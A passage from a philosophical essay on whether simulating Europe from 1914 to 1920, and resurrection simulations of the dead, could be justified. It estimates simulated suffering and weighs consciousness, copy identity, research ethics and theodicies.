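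Those fifteen millionths of a second would contain an enormous number of dead children. Through most of history roughly a quarter of babies died in their first year, and nearly half of all children died before they grew up. Among 100 billion people, that means more than 40 billion children. (It also means that an average life of 50 years is too long, and a more realistic 30 would reduce the computing by two fifths.)

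In each run of the institute's project, 450 million people live for seven years, which makes 3.15 billion years of life. A thousand runs contain 3.15 trillion years, almost two thirds of the 5 trillion in Bostrom's entire human history.

Historians' estimates of the deaths in this period differ by millions, so round figures are enough here. Between eight and nine million European soldiers died in the war, and influenza killed around two and a half million people in Europe. The table's figure for infant deaths is based on assumed rates of 25 births a year per thousand people and 150 deaths in the first year of life per thousand births, both plausible averages for the continent at the time.

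| Deaths | One run | A thousand runs, all with the war |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 8.5 million | 8.5 billion |
| Influenza victims | 2.5 million | 2.5 billion |
| Infants | 12 million | 12 billion |
| Total | 23 million | 23 billion |

The table leaves out famine, typhus, the civilian victims of the Russian civil war, and all adults who died of ordinary causes such as tuberculosis. Among the deaths it counts, infants outnumber soldiers. If the institute found a way to avoid the war, that run would spare most of the soldiers but few of the infants.

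Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering, since some are quick and many of the worst injuries are not fatal. If the deaths in the table involved an average of one week of severe suffering each, a single run would contain about 440,000 years of it, and a thousand runs about 440 million years. The suffering of the wounded, the hungry and the bereaved would add to these totals.

These are years as the simulated people would experience them. By Bostrom's figures, the planet-sized computer would finish a run in a hundred-millionth of a second or less. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of a pain should be measured by an outside clock or by how long it feels. Felt time seems the better measure here. A simulated man who lies wounded between the trenches all night experiences a whole night, and if the outside clock counted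 instead, the institute running the simulation could make his suffering negligible by buying a faster computer.

Animals would raise the total further. By common estimates, about eight million horses, mules and donkeys died in the war, and a full re-creation would also contain cattle, dogs and the rats in the trenches. Insects would be the most numerous by far. Chalmers notes that whether insects are conscious is controversial, but he thinks it very plausible that they feel pain if they are.

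Bostrom's estimates count only human brains. The fruit fly in the recent wiring map has about one neuron for every 500,000 in a human brain, so if computing grows in line with the number of neurons, emulating half a million flies would take as much computing as emulating one person. One often-quoted estimate puts the world's insects at ten quintillion (10^19). If Europe had a hundredth of them, emulating their nervous systems would take about 400 times as much computing as emulating all the people. An institute with a limited budget would almost certainly model insects crudely. Modelling horses crudely would be harder, because a gun crew's survival could depend on whether its horses panicked.

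### Acting without knowing

One way to deal with uncertainty about consciousness is to multiply the possible harm by the probability that it is real. Chalmers reasons this way about zombies. He is inclined to think they do not matter, but he argues that if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, it is reasonable to let one chicken die to save a thousand zombies.

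Suppose the reviewer gives only a 1% chance that the institute's Europeans would be conscious, far below the 88% that the specialists surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave for brain simulations being capable of experience. One run would then count as much as 230,000 certain deaths, and the whole project as much as 230 million. The project would count for less than a single death only if the reviewer put the chance of consciousness below one in 23 billion, and no argument about the nature of the mind justifies that much confidence.

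A common objection to this method is that very unlikely possibilities can dominate the result if enough is at stake. For example, a reviewer who gives integrated information theory some credence might have to worry about the combined experience of all the world's light sensors. Some philosophers therefore recommend ignoring probabilities below some threshold, though any particular threshold looks arbitrary. The objection has little force in the institute's case, because respectable theories predict that the simulated people would be conscious, so the probability is not tiny.

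A more troubling problem is that the probabilities are largely guesswork. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often emulated brains are conscious, and one careful person might say 5% where another says 80%. That difference could determine whether simulating a village is acceptable, but for the institute's project even 5% gives more than a billion expected deaths.

Another problem with multiplying is that the thousand runs are not independent. Either emulations on the institute's computer are conscious and all 23 billion deaths are real, or none are. The expected figure of 230 million deaths is therefore not a possible outcome. A reviewer who is especially anxious to avoid the worst outcome would treat a 1% chance of 23 billion deaths as worse than 230 million certain ones, and multiplying does not account for this.

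The probability that the simulated people would be conscious does not determine whether their lives would be good on balance, because it discounts their happy years and their miserable ones by the same proportion. It does matter when the reviewer weighs harm to them against benefits to people outside the simulation, such as historical knowledge, because the institute would gain those benefits whether or not anyone suffered.

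### Whether an exact replay adds anything

We have so far counted each run separately, but the institute might check its results with an exact replay. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom asks whether two identical brain states produce two experiences or one. He calls the two-experience view Duplication, and the view that there is one experience with two physical bases Unification. If Unification is true, the replay adds no suffering.

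Bostrom defends Duplication, arguing that it is hard to believe torturing someone becomes less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pain. It would also make experience depend on remote coincidences. For example, your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that occurred nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

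In 2008, a mailing-list contributor who signed himself Bruno called the argument from the infinite universe wishful thinking. The complaint is partly fair, because a view can be disastrous for ethics and still be true. But Bostrom also has an argument based on evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will get 3.1 by a fluke. If Duplication is true, correct readings vastly outnumber flukes, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence of the true temperature. If Unification is true, each possible experience exists only once, so flukes are as common as correct readings and the reading is not evidence of anything. Anyone who trusts measurements and thinks the universe is infinite therefore has a reason to accept Duplication that does not depend on ethics.

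The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found is Arnold Zuboff's *One Self* (1990). Zuboff imagines that you and a duplicate lie unconscious side by side while surgeons exchange your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who the person is, and that even if one person wakes up in both places, there can still be two experiences of waking.

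A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises a further possibility, that there are two experiences but the second matters less. This has some appeal for pleasure, since a second copy of the same happy afternoon adds no variety to the world. It is less appealing for pain, because a second man in identical agony needs help as much as the first.

Duplication has awkward consequences too. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. Once the halves can no longer affect each other, two computers are running the same mind, so there are two streams of experience. Some real computers perform each calculation on two separate circuits to catch errors. If the institute used such a machine, it might double all the suffering without changing anything its historians could see. Bostrom thinks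 leaky insulation or unreliable parts could even make the number of experiences a fraction, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind, though the experience would feel no different. A fraction of an experience is hard to picture, but he points out that unreliable parts raise the same problem for a single computer, so it does not count against Duplication in particular.

If the institute only wanted to see a run again, it could avoid the issue by playing a recording. On Kanai and Ma's definition, a system carries out a computation only if it would have responded correctly to other inputs. *Précis of Reality+* by Chalmers likewise holds that computation requires facts about what would have happened under other conditions. A recording of a soldier's brain states would show the same sequence whatever the input, so by this standard playing it would carry out no computation and produce no new experience.

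None of this reduces the total much for the thousand runs in the application, because they are variant runs. The Sarajevo variant can match the original run exactly until the archduke's driver takes a different road on 28 June 1914, and a believer in Unification would count those months, which make up 7% of the seven years, only once. After that the two histories diverge, and people begin to have experiences that nobody had in the other run. A shepherd in the far north might live the same days in both runs for a little longer, until the first newspaper or conscription notice reached him. But if a soldier dies at a different river in a different month, his death counts in full on either view.

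## Whether causing that suffering could be justified

Bostrom doubts that creating another human race would be wrong, because most of us think it good that humanity exists. He doesn't develop the point, but the institute could argue from it by comparing itself with parents.

### The comparison with having children

In each run of the institute's project, mothers would give birth to about 79 million babies, and about 12 million of these would die within a year. Parents in the real Europe of 1914 faced the same odds. They knew it, too, since most families had lost a child or had neighbours who had. Yet hardly anyone thinks they did wrong by having children. The institute could therefore argue:

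1. It is permissible to create someone who will suffer and may die young, as long as that person can expect a life worth living.
2. People in the simulation can expect the same sort of life as people in the Europe of 1914.
3. Creating people by computation is not morally different from creating them by conception.
4. So it is permissible to create the people in the simulation.

Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that simulated people matter as much as the rest of us cannot reject the third step just because simulated people are created on a computer instead of being born. They have to find another difference between what simulators do and what parents do.

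Bostrom's remark gives the argument less support than it seems to. A woman can be glad that she exists and still condemn the forced marriage that led to her birth. Similarly, we can value humanity's existence without thinking that someone who had designed our history, including its plagues, would have acted well.

The comparison can also count against the institute. *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds* (Shea, 2017) mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that no life is good enough to justify creating it, so having children is wrong too. A follower of Benatar could accept the comparison and still reject the institute's application. But few people agree with him, so most opponents of the project need another reply.

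### Victims who would not otherwise exist

The institute might add that it makes nobody worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now instead of waiting until she is older. Her son has a hard start in life, but if she had waited, she would have had a different child, so waiting would not have been better for him. This is an example of the non-identity problem, in which an act can seem wrong because of what happens to a person who would never have existed without it. The same reasoning applies to a simulated private who dies on the Somme. He would not have existed without the simulation, so if his life was worth having, the institute has not left him worse off.

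Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. He therefore did not conclude that the girl chose well. An institute that followed this principle would create happier people, unless it expected to learn enough to make up for the difference.

Some philosophers of religion have defended God in a similar way. According to *Why God allows undeserved horrendous evil*, any change in how the materials of a person's origin came together would produce a mere duplicate of that person. If so, a God who had prevented the world's horrors would have created other people instead of us. The article also raises the objection that the agents in Parfit's examples act wrongly, so God would too.

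The non-identity problem helps the institute less than it would help God, because every run starts with 450 million people already in place. Once the run has begun, the institute can let the archduke's driver take the wrong turning or stop him, and the same people will be alive the next morning either way. A man who loses his legs in 1916 can therefore complain that the institute could have kept him whole. (Children conceived after the outbreak of war are a different matter, since a war changes who meets whom.)

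The institute could reply that it would never have started a run in which it had to prevent the war, so this man would otherwise not have existed. That may be true, but it is a poor excuse. A father might say just as truthfully that he had a son only because he expected to send him down a mine at six. We would still think he wrongs the boy by sending him.

### How a simulator differs from a parent

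Some of the lives in the simulation would not be worth living. A baby who catches whooping cough at three weeks and dies at five weeks has very little good in its life to outweigh the pain. Shea proposes, as a minimum, that nobody should create a virtual world whose inhabitants have, on average, lives not worth living. The institute's Europe would probably pass this test, but a world can pass it and still contain millions of such lives. If just a tenth of the infants who died had lives not worth living, each run would contain 1.2 million of them. The institute cannot use the non-identity problem to defend creating these infants, because it applies only to people whose lives are worth living.

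The adults' lives would also be shorter than they seem. A man of thirty who dies on the Marne in September 1914 remembers his childhood, his first job and his wedding, but he has existed only since January. The institute cannot weigh his happy years against his death, because nobody in the simulation lived them.

A mother in 1914 could do little about her baby's chances of dying of diphtheria, whereas the institute could leave the disease out of the program. This difference counts against a defense the institute might offer, that parents take such risks too and that it gives each baby the same chances as a real baby had in 1914. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that anyone with the power to design a world probably also has the power to improve it. He thinks creators owe us benevolence if they are responsible for both our existence and how well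 our lives go. He adds that a child's death by murder or neglect is worse than the same child's death in an accident that nobody could foresee. By this reasoning, a simulated death from diphtheria is worse than a real one in 1914, because somebody decided to include the disease.

The institute could say that leaving out diseases would make its re-creation less accurate. This is true, but it means the institute keeps diphtheria for its own purposes, even though the parents of 1914 would have given almost anything to be rid of the disease.

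Shea grants that human creators have limited power and knowledge, so we should not demand the best possible world from them. But they can still compare worlds. In his example, the average inhabitant of a zombie apocalypse would clearly be worse off than someone in a rich world devoted to art and science. The institute can make a similar comparison much more easily, because historians have described Europe between 1914 and 1920 in detail.

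The institute would also differ from parents in knowing beforehand about much of the suffering. In a run that follows the original history, it could look up many of the dead by name. In the variant runs, it would not know whether war would break out, but it would still know roughly how many infants would die. Foreknowledge does not by itself make it wrong to create someone. Suppose a couple learned that any son they had would enjoy twenty happy years and then die in battle. Many couples would hesitate, but it is not obvious that they would wrong him by having him. However, the institute could also stop the shell it knew would kill a soldier, just as a father who knew when and where his son would die would keep him at home.

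### What a research ethics board would require

Schwitzgebel asks what kind of ethics review board would approve our world if it were an experiment. The reviewer can ask the institute the same question. Modern rules for research on human beings go back to the Nuremberg Code, ten conditions that American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners.

The Code first requires voluntary consent, which the institute cannot obtain in advance because its subjects do not exist yet. Boards allow some research on people who cannot consent, such as infants and unconscious patients. Usually someone representing the subject's interests must agree, and the research must either carry little risk or offer the subject some benefit. The institute would have to be both guardian and experimenter. The risk would not be small either. In a run that included the war, about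 one person in 23 would die as a soldier, of influenza or in infancy, and the institute would end all the survivors' lives in December 1920.

Whoever runs a simulation of 1914 could pause it on the first day and ask every adult in it for consent. But those adults would then know that they were simulated, and researchers could learn little about the real 1914 from what they did next. And unlike a volunteer who withdraws from a drug trial, a simulated person who refused could not go home.

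The Code also requires researchers to avoid all unnecessary suffering and to seek results that they cannot get by other means. A board could use these conditions to exclude everything after August 1914, when the war had already begun, but the remaining months would still contain about a million infant deaths. Another condition rules out experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps where the researchers are also subjects. The institute's historians do not propose to be subjects, so this exception would not apply.

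Many people would object on Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Taking a taxi uses the driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because he has agreed to the arrangement and can stop if he feels ill. To tell whether the institute treats its subjects merely as means, the reviewer could ask what it would give up for their sake. The institute would be giving their interests some weight if it accepted a less accurate result to spare the infants, or kept the survivors alive after 1920, but it offers neither in its present application.

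The suffering would not be justified merely because, as the institute might object, these rules protect people who exist independently of the research, whereas its own subjects exist because of it. Laboratory mice also exist because of research, and many countries still require scientists to use alternatives where they can, use as few animals as possible and limit their pain. Having bred a thousand colonies of mice to be burned would not justify burning them.

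### What the main moral theories imply

Total utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total happiness it produces minus the total suffering, is the theory most favourable to the institute. If each death again involves a week of severe suffering, a run that included the war would contain about 7,000 years of life for every year spent dying. If ordinary life in 1914 was good on the whole, the happiness would outweigh the dying unless a week of dying is thousands of times as bad as an ordinary week is good. Wounds, hunger and grief would add to the suffering. If they made the total amount of severe suffering a hundred times larger, there would be only about 70 years of life for each year of it, and the result would be much less certain.

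Even if the happiness outweighed the suffering, a total utilitarian would compare the simulation with other uses of the computer. Simulating seven years of a prosperous Europe with vaccines and no war would produce more happiness. The institute's simulation would be preferable only if the knowledge it produced were worth the difference.

If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, as Xia and colleagues estimated, then, counting only deaths, a single run that killed 23 million would save as many lives as it took if its findings made such a war about half a percentage point less likely. That is a great deal to expect from a study of 1914, since governments already have a century of books on the subject. A thousand such runs would kill more people than they could save, even if they were certain to prevent the nuclear war.

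All these sums depend on the assumption that one person's happy years can make up for another person's agony. People with suffering-focused views reject this assumption or give happiness much less weight. On the strictest version, only suffering counts, so no number of pleasant summers can compensate for one child's meningitis. Someone who holds this version would refuse the institute's application, but would have to approve a simulation that prevented more suffering than it caused. The strict version also implies that, other things being equal, it would be better if nobody had any more children, which many people consider a good reason to reject it.

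Defenders of rights consider what the institute may do to each person, regardless of the total balance of happiness and suffering. If simulated people have the same rights as everyone else, an infantryman has a right not to face shellfire for the sake of a historian's question, and the contentment of a baker in Lisbon does not cancel that right. The institute's best answer is the non-identity problem, that the infantryman would not have existed without the simulation and so is not made worse off by it. This answer works only if rights forbid nothing more than making people worse off than they would otherwise have been. The better view seems to be that rights also forbid certain treatment of anyone who exists, since this explains what is wrong with sending the boy down the mine. Many defenders of rights accept exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, but curiosity about the July crisis would not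 justify one.

Virtue ethicists judge the project by the character of the people who carry it out. Wanting to understand a catastrophe is admirable, but it is more callous to repeat the catastrophe nine hundred times to make an estimate about three times as precise. On this view, two institutes that run the same program could deserve to be judged differently if one ran it reluctantly to stop an epidemic in its own world and the other ran it for an exhibition. Critics see this as a weakness, because the simulated soldiers would suffer equally in both cases. A virtue ethicist could reply that a compassionate person would care about the soldiers' suffering and would therefore look very hard for an alternative.

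### Excuses first offered on God's behalf

Philosophers of religion have long asked why a good God would allow wars and plagues. Their proposed answers, called theodicies, are relevant here because, as Bostrom notes, simulators are like gods to the people they simulate, in that they create the world those people see, can break its physical laws and can monitor everything that happens in it.

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) thinks that the familiar theodicies work about as well for simulators as for God. For example, a world may contain enough good to outweigh its evils, so that creating it, perhaps alongside other good worlds, is better than not creating it. This would answer the complaint that the institute could simulate happier people instead, because with enough computing power it could do both. But the argument works only if some people's happiness can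 make up for other people's suffering, as in total utilitarianism. Chalmers suspects that our world's creator, if it has one, is "at best morally imperfect".

The online essay *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis* considers a much stricter standard, under which a good simulator would not create beings that suffer at all. Every parent fails this standard too, so it would be unfair to apply it only to the institute.

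Schwitzgebel thinks that a creator who allows terrible suffering either cannot prevent it or prefers not to. He calls the first kind of creator pathetic and says that a world with billions of suffering people needs "a good user interface". If the institute said it had no way to step in, the reviewer could reply that it should not have built a world in which it couldn't intervene.

In *Natural evil*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2020) uses simulators to defend God. Theists can blame murder and war on human free choice, but not earthquakes or childhood cancer. Dainton suggests that these "natural evils" also result from free choices, made by the flawed beings who programmed our world. He compares the amount of disease in our world to the amount of violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* games, and blames the designers for both. He also points out that humans have one copy of a certain tumour-suppressing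 gene while elephants have twenty, which suggests that a designer could have protected us better. His solution has an ancient precedent in the teaching of Basilides, a second-century religious teacher who held that lesser deities had made our world, the lowest of 365 heavens.

Dainton's solution shifts the blame for apparently natural evils from God to the simulators. Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson (2025), in *The Omission Theodicy*, call this kind of explanation a "subsumption theodicy", a term they take from Dustin Crummett's 2021 defence of the simulation solution. It treats apparently natural evils as moral evils, which means that somebody did wrong by causing or allowing them. The simulators might have been reckless rather than cruel, for instance if they thought their creations probably felt nothing and went ahead without finding out. The reviewer can learn from this without believing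 in God or the simulation hypothesis, because philosophers who defend this solution blame evils such as childhood cancer on people who did what the institute is asking permission to do.

Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that this solution requires believers to accept too much. Theists who are certain that both God and natural evil exist would have to accept that God did not design our universe, and that it is most likely a computer simulation. Johnson calls this position "very unpalatable". Dainton replies that how acceptable it is depends on how serious a problem natural evil is for a believer and on whether there are better solutions, but neither of them suggests that the simulators acted well.

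Cutter and Swenson also dislike the simulation solution. They say that it raises doubts about whether the past was real and weakens the doctrine that God created our universe. They propose instead that free beings could have prevented natural evils and culpably failed to do so. In one version, God tells angels to steer evolution away from parasites and needless pain, and they abandon the job. In another, an alien civilization realizes that life on other planets will probably evolve to suffer. It considers an expensive plan to prevent this but, largely out of self-interest, does nothing.

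If those aliens are guilty, the institute could hardly excuse itself by saying that it merely let history take its course. Unlike the aliens, who did not create anyone on Earth or cause any suffering there, the institute would have created the soldiers, the guns and the influenza virus, and it could easily prevent each death.

Cutter and Swenson also discuss the objection that the benefits of giving angels or aliens such responsibility are "just not worth" the horrors that result when they fail. They reply in part that benefits to beings with greater mental capacities might matter more. A posthuman simulator might like this idea, since it would give a historian's curiosity more weight against a private's pain. But the reply conflicts with the principle that allowing an evil must ultimately benefit the victim. Cutter and Swenson doubt this principle because it is sometimes permissible to allow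 harm to one person for a vastly greater good. They also suggest, as a compromise, applying the principle to persons but not to animals. This would not help the institute, because its victims would be persons.

### Which excuses a limited simulator could use

Shea asks whether several theodicies could also justify human beings who create virtual worlds for their own satisfaction. Critics of one of these, the free-will theodicy, say that God could have created only people who would freely choose to do good. This criticism does not apply to human creators, who cannot predict every choice. Nor could they easily write a program that prevented every harm, since the program would have to determine how the computer's states relate to people's well-being. But Shea holds that creators are to blame if they could have made more peaceful political conditions or less violent people.

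Free will is an even weaker excuse in the institute's case. Theologians value it partly because it gives people responsibility for how things turn out. Cutter and Swenson point out that this responsibility has little value for someone who cannot understand what is at stake, such as a five-year-old in charge of nuclear weapons. Many of the statesmen of July 1914 had little idea what sort of war they were starting, and the infants and horses who died had no say in it.

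Another theodicy holds that people can plan their lives only in a world with regular natural laws, and that such laws sometimes lead to disaster. Shea accepts that virtual worlds need regular laws too, and that some suffering may follow. But he says creators could avoid much of it by changing the starting conditions, for instance by leaving out certain diseases. A simulation of Europe could omit the 1918 influenza virus without changing the laws of biology.

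Shea also argues that human creators cannot justify suffering by claiming that it improves their subjects' characters, because they do not know how to design a world where it would. He doubts that they could build an afterlife good enough to make up for a ruined life, though this is part of the hope behind resurrection simulations. He also thinks that they must give their subjects some way to discover the truth about their world, just as parents should not deceive their adult children about their genetic history. The institute, however, would have to keep its subjects ignorant for seven years.

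Shea allows that his objections might have less force against a world created for a more important purpose, such as scientific research that would benefit people in other worlds. Dainton describes how an honest researcher might end up creating such a world. Only an omniscient being may be able to predict how a complex system containing living things will develop, so researchers might have to build it and watch to find out.

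The best excuse available to a simulator with limited knowledge is that it cannot learn the answer any other way, and for some purposes that might be enough. If a new disease was killing millions of people outside, every simpler model had failed, and re-creating one village for a month would show how to stop it, a defender of rights might still object, but many others would approve. The institute, which wants to know whether a different turning in Sarajevo would have prevented the war, cannot make the same case, because no lives depend on its answer and it has not shown that simpler models would fail. Its ignorance would also excuse less as the project went on. It might not know what the change would do before the first run, but by the five hundredth it would have a good idea of what was about to happen to the people inside.

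## Re-creating the dead in order to bring them back

Unlike the institute, which would make its soldiers suffer for the benefit of historians, a resurrection simulation would re-create the same war for the soldiers' own sake. This is the strongest case for re-creating a painful past, because it offers a benefit to the people who suffer, as ethics boards usually require of risky research on people who cannot consent.

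The idea depends on a view of death as a loss of information, which Turchin (2019) sets out in *You only live twice*, a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. He says the lost information is mainly about how the neurons in a brain connect, and that resurrection means reconstructing it. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian philosopher who earlier proposed raising the dead by technology, thought it necessary to preserve their atoms.

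### Turchin's method

In a paper also called *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin sets out the procedure:

1. A future AI collects everything that survives about the past, including archives, photographs, people's memories, and DNA from graves, old furniture or soil.
2. It simulates human history from a known starting point, perhaps the invention of writing or the beginning of the twentieth century, and steers events towards known outcomes. Homer has to write the *Iliad*.
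3. Whenever somebody in the simulation dies, the AI records the state of that person's mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and works out only their effects.
5. By the end, it has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It moves them into a second simulation, an afterlife that at first resembles what their religion led them to expect, and gradually teaches them the truth.

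Turchin wants to simulate everyone because lives overlap. To re-create one person, the AI must also simulate much of the lives of the hundreds or thousands of people that person met. Simulating everyone also lets the AI use each piece of evidence to re-create many people. If a town had a tower, for example, everybody who lived there knew about it.

Steering the simulation to match history could be the cruellest part of re-creating the dead. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge* suggests finding an event with few participants and a known result, such as a spelling bee or a baseball game, then adjusting the participants' minds and rerunning the event until it produces that result. For soldiers, the event might be a trench raid with a surviving casualty list. Every rerun would wound and kill people, most of whom would then be rejected for not matching the record. A simulator who gave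 an afterlife only to those who matched would abandon all the others.

### How much the records could recover

Anders Sandberg estimates in *How many persons can there be* (2012) that specifying someone's brain would take about 20 petabits (2 × 10^16 bits), even on the generous assumption that two brains belong to the same person if 90% of their connections match. A person who revealed 10,000 useful bits every second would take more than 63,000 years to reveal that much.

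A soldier who died in 1916 revealed far less information about himself. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so a hundred letters of 2,000 characters each contain about 200,000 bits. His DNA would add about 20 megabytes that distinguish him from other people. Together these make up less than a hundred-millionth of the information Sandberg requires. Knowing his village and regiment would help, but two people can live through the same events and become quite different.

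The problem gets worse for earlier centuries, and Turchin thinks the uncertainty grows exponentially. Records decay, and people used to leave fewer of them. If half the evidence disappeared with each generation, only about a thousandth would survive for someone who lived ten generations ago. Errors also spread, since an AI that gets a grandfather wrong will also get the father's childhood home wrong. Turchin expects good results only for people who lived recently.

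In *Resurrection through simulation*, a forum post that proposed the idea before Turchin's paper, Cannell (2012) argues that an imperfect resurrection can still be worth something. Defenders of the idea added in the discussion that much of the brain does nearly the same job in everyone, and that a re-created grandfather need only be consistent with the surviving evidence. But this standard is easiest to meet for the people we know least about. A grandson who knows only a page of facts about his grandfather would accept any of countless different men. Turchin calls this "immortality-for-others" and considers it a very weak form of immortality.

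Another proposal is to create between a thousand and a million plausible versions of each person, in the hope that the original would have recognized himself in one of them. But choosing among a million versions settles only about twenty yes-or-no questions about a person, so the method works only if the simulator can already answer almost all the others from records. A simulator also could not try every possible brain. A commenter on *resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* calculates that even a computer the size of the observable universe would be far too slow.

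Turchin's solution to missing information about the dead relies on other universes. Suppose Bob remembers a dead friend only as John S. and knows that the surname was Smith or Simpson. He uses a random quantum event to choose which man to re-create. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, John Smith wakes up in half of the resulting branches and John Simpson in the other half. Bob's friend was in fact Smith, but elsewhere in the multiverse a second Bob, whose friend was Simpson, does the same. Each Bob re-creates the wrong man in half of his branches, but across both sets of branches, Smith and Simpson each wake up as often as if both Bobs had known the right name.

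With a real mind, far more would be missing than one surname, so simulators in an enormous number of universes would have to cooperate without being able to communicate. Turchin admits that the many-worlds interpretation may be false. Even if it is true, the man who wakes up in our world will almost certainly be someone who never lived in it, and he will have lived through a war in the simulation.

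A more extravagant plan would avoid guesswork by dismantling the Earth, measuring its particles, and using a quantum computer with about a third of Jupiter's mass to calculate backwards to the state of every brain that ever lived. However, light and gas have always escaped from the Earth, taking information with them. Cannell, otherwise an optimist, thinks reversing all the physics would require ridiculous amounts of information and computation.

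### Particular people or happier new ones

The obvious objection to all these plans is that the same computers could create new people who never suffer. Cannell replies that we tend to care most about ourselves, then about family and friends, and less about people with whom we have little in common. A civilization that shares these feelings will value a recovered grandmother above a vaguely historical stranger, and the stranger above somebody entirely new. Cannell adds that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do, and that great joy afterwards could make their suffering relatively small. Cannell therefore thinks that creating particular people who suffer first, but whom we value more, can be preferable to creating generic people who never suffer. This applies especially to lost loved ones, though Cannell thinks many other historical people "may be brought along for the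 ride".

If a simulator re-creates the First World War to bring back one grandmother, most of the suffering falls on other people, millions of whom die in the simulated war. Her family's love gives them a reason to want her back, but it hardly entitles them to inflict a war on strangers.

A commenter on Cannell's post objects that neither the dead person nor the new one exists when the simulator decides, so the choice is between two new minds, one modelled on somebody who once lived and one built to a better design. Turchin responds that society cares for terminally ill patients even though it could produce healthy babies for less money. But those patients are alive and will benefit from the care, so the comparison works only if resurrection benefits the person who died. Turchin also thinks that we have obligations to our parents, and that anyone we brought back would have the same obligations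 to theirs, so that resurrecting one person commits us to resurrecting everyone.

### Whether the man who wakes is the man who died

Suppose a shell fragment tears open a private's stomach on the Somme in July 1916, and he dies two days later, aged twenty-two. A simulator re-creates his life from birth to death and then gives him three hundred good years.

Chalmers calls re-creating a mind from records "reconstructive uploading", and asks whether an Einstein rebuilt this way would be Einstein. On the optimistic view, it is as if Einstein had woken from a long coma. On the pessimistic view, the reconstruction is a copy, and the real Einstein is still dead. Someone who thinks a person survives only if their brain or body does will be a pessimist. Someone who thinks survival depends on psychological continuity, such as the preservation of memories, can be an optimist. On a third theory, a person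 survives as whatever later being is most closely related to them, which might be a reconstruction if nothing else is left.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being copied even in much easier cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight percent said the traveller survives and 31% said the traveller dies. The machine has a complete record of the traveller, whereas a simulator re-creating a dead person has only some of their letters and perhaps some DNA.

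Even a perfect match might not be enough. Chalmers points out that even if he had a twin identical to him down to the last molecule, he would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin. In the discussion of Cannell's post, a defender of resurrection argues that a file scanned from a brain and an identical file produced at random are the same bits, with no trace of where they came from. That is true of files, but most psychological theories require the later person's memories to come from the earlier person's life. The private's real memories influenced his letters, and through them a small part of the re-created mind, but the simulator made up the rest. So even a philosopher who would step into the duplicating machine has good reason to doubt that this man is the private.

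If survival comes in degrees, as Cannell's view suggests, a simulation might partly restore the dead private. But if the simulated man is only one-twentieth the original, he still feels all the pain of the wound, and the private gets only one-twentieth of the benefit of being brought back.

The simulated man is much more likely to reach the afterlife himself, because the simulator can record his mind completely. The man who suffered in the simulation would therefore probably get the three hundred good years, even if the man who died in 1916 never does.

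### Whether he has to live through it again

The advocate of dismantling the Earth claims that exact re-creation would be ethical, partly because the suffering has already happened. But repeated suffering hurts as much as the original. On the view that Bostrom calls Unification, however, an exact replay would add no suffering. This argument would not apply to the other methods, because they only approximate the past.

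The same advocate suggests running history in reverse, so that people emerge at the end of their lives with their suffering behind them. This would spare the people it reached first. But to reach the private, the computer would have to work back through everything since 1916, including the entire life of a woman born in 1917 who died in an air raid in 1943. It would still compute all her brain states, including the painful ones, only in the opposite order.

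Turchin's fourth step is to skip the worst moments, but he sets the threshold high, at something like burning to death, which most people never experience. He also acknowledges that if the AI could predict what suffering does to a mind without simulating it, it would not need the simulation at all. His example is a man who has to decide, after a night of toothache, whether to pay for an implant. Simulating the night would show what he decides, while skipping it and picking his decision at random would spare him the pain but might produce a different man. Turchin concludes that anyone who wants an exact copy of themselves must go through all their suffering again.

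This does not apply to the private's death, and no resurrection simulation needs anyone to die in pain. The two days the private spent dying affected none of his later decisions, because he did not live to make any. The simulator could record his mind just before the shell landed, and he would wake up missing two days, as people sometimes do after a concussion.

His two years in the army are a harder problem, since they probably changed him. Turchin describes a less demanding method in which the AI takes a general model of a human mind, implants memories, and adjusts it until it behaves like the dead person. He expects a rough result, something like a very advanced chatbot. If the method worked well enough to produce a conscious man, he would remember a bombardment he had never been through.

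Implanting such memories could itself harm him, because he might wake up with nightmares and grief for his friends, though this would normally harm him much less than two years of war. How bad it is depends partly on who he is. If he is the private, the memories are true, and he might not want to forget the friends he lost. If he is somebody new, the simulator has given him another man's grief and a false belief about his own past.

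### Whether three hundred good years could make up for it

The private's three hundred good years give him more than 50,000 good days for each day of dying. Maitzen, a philosopher of religion, argues that paying someone after harming them may compensate for the harm but does not justify it. Justification would require something like the harm being necessary to prevent a worse one. A simulator who can give the private three hundred good years can do so without making him suffer at the Somme, unless simulating the Somme is necessary to recover this particular man.

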